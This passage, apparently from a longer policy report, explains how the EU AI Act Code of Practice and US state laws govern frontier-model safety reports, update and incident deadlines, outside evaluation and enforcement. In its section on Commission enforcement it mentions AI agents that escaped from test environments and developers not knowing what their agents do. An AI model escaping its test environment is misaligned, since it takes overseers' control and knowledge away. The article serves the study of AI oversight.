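- a detailed justification for treating the risks as acceptable, with the safety margin
- all the results that bear on those risks, with the method, scoring, elicitation and any human baselines
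- at least five random samples of what the model received and produced in each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks
- the access, time and other resources that internal and outside evaluators had
- reports by outside evaluators where confidentiality allows, or the reason there was no outside evaluation
- plans for developing the model over the next six months

The random samples are better than the single example question that STREAM and the Frontier Model Forum recommend, because a developer can choose a flattering example. Random samples may also reveal a broken tool or refusals marked as failures.

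The most important wording on conditions of validity is in Measure 7.2, which requires the report to state the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which the justification would no longer hold. These conditions concern events after release, unlike STREAM's falsification conditions, which are test results that would have changed the developer's mind before release. A reviewer should want both kinds of conditions stated.

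The measure does not require the conditions to be measurable, although the Code requires the risk levels a developer defines to be measurable. A signatory could list "a significant increase in capability" and arguably comply. The measure also does not cover conditions that nobody could reasonably foresee, and a developer has little incentive to anticipate many.

Most readers will never see the conditions under which the justification fails. The AI Office gets the report without redactions, unless national security law requires some. The public gets a summary only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The summary must describe the results and safeguards in general terms, but the Code does not say that it must include these conditions. A business that builds on the model may therefore add a tool without knowing that, according to the report, the tool invalidates the safety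 argument.

The developer may also deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith. In the meantime, the developer sends an interim version with the justification, the conditions and any major changes in the wider risks. The regulator may therefore lack most of the evidence supporting the argument for up to three weeks after release.

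### When the report has to change

A signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The Code's examples cover nearly every event in the table above: a listed condition comes true, the model gains tools or further training, people start using it differently, a serious incident or near miss occurs, or new findings cast doubt on the tests.

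If a developer changes a model on the market in a way that calls for an update, it must finish the new assessment and report before customers get the change. M's developer would have had to redo its case before it switched on the terminal. For other events that call for an update, the deadline is only "a reasonable amount of time". The Code also requires a company to update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's abilities, tendencies and tools have not changed, a more capable model will replace it within a month, or the model counts as similarly safe.

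That first exception assumes that a model's risk stays the same if the model does, which is doubtful because attackers can find better ways of using it. Strictly, a newly discovered jailbreak would still be a reason to update, but someone at the company would have to notice it, and a fixed date was supposed to avoid relying on that.

Incidents have tighter deadlines. A signatory has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Each deadline runs from when the signatory learns of its model's involvement.

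### Whether Europe requires outside evaluation

Press accounts disagree on whether the AI Act requires outside evaluation. NPR reported that the Act recommends outside evaluators but does not require them. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the Act requires very capable models to be tested by outside experts.

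Article 55 of the Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, and a recital (an explanatory passage that is not itself binding) mentions internal or independent external testing, "as appropriate". The Code is firmer on external testing. Signatories "will ensure" that qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is a similarly safe model or the company searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

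Signing the Code is optional. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a developer may show that it complies with the Act in other ways. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Signatories therefore commit to outside evaluation, with exceptions, while a company that doesn't sign can argue that its own testing is enough. Virkkunen's remark suggests that the Commission would not easily accept that argument.

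The Code also requires an independent evaluator to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, and to be free of the developer's control in reaching conclusions. It says evaluators should get enough time, and that at least 20 business days is suitable for most tests, but SecureBio got only four for GPT-6 Astra.

### What the Commission can demand, and what it has done

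Until August 2026, the European Commission could ask for access to AI models but could not require it. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber in May, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos had not led to access to that model.

On 2 August the AI Office gained the power to request technical documents from developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market, and puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

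The European Commission sent its first formal requests under the EU AI Act in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered safety, security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The requests are legally binding, and a company can be fined for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office may do its own evaluation of the model.

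On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had been reporting incidents, but that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies don't always know what their agents are doing. This is a serious problem for rules that depend on triggers, because a developer can't report an event it hasn't detected.

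Enforcement seems to have gone no further than those questions by December 2026. Virkkunen said the first steps are always requests for information and that formal investigations could follow. She was still waiting for her staff to analyse the answers to the earlier requests.

Any penalty could take years to impose. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that, under draft rules from October, any of six kinds of investigative step would restart the five-year limit on fines, up to ten years in total. The Code requires signatories to keep detailed records of their tests and safeguards for at least ten years after a model goes on the market, so the evidence should still be available if an investigation starts late.

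It is unclear whether the AI Office has enough people to read it all. When the Code appeared, its chairs called for 100 staff in the AI safety unit, in a statement on Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had drafted the rules for about five to 15 companies and warned that the Act's threshold for computing power might soon cover hundreds of models. Even if companies state clearly when their evidence expires, a short-staffed regulator may have nobody to check the dates.

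### American laws and the White House accord

American state laws require less detail about individual results. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework. With each new or substantially modified model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and outsiders' role in them. These documents are mainly for the public, but developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and send it regular summaries of risks from models in internal use. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

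SB 53 requires a developer's framework to explain what would trigger a revision of the framework and how the developer decides that a modified model needs a new report. The law doesn't require a list of conditions under which the conclusion about a particular model would fail, and it gives neither office a power like the AI Office's to evaluate the model itself. It does help readers by requiring a developer that redacts a published document to describe what kind of information is missing and justify the omission.

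California's two laws of 2026 concern the people and organizations that assess AI. AB 1405 began as a bill to enrol AI auditors with the state, and SB 813 began as a plan for state-designated private bodies to certify developers. Both ideas would help a reader judge who is vouching for an assessment, but not when the assessment expires.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's approach. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents to the state within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will read the reports, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act focuses on protocols and incidents, so reviewers should not expect it to make developers state when a test result stops being valid. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits from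 2028. An auditor could ask a developer for such a statement even where the law doesn't require one, and compare it with the system in use.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026, signed by executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia, has no legal force. NPR reports that they promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The auditor can demand only what the company has agreed to show. A company could strengthen its promise by writing into the auditor's contract the conditions under which its safety evidence stays valid, and a duty to call the auditor back when one of them fails.
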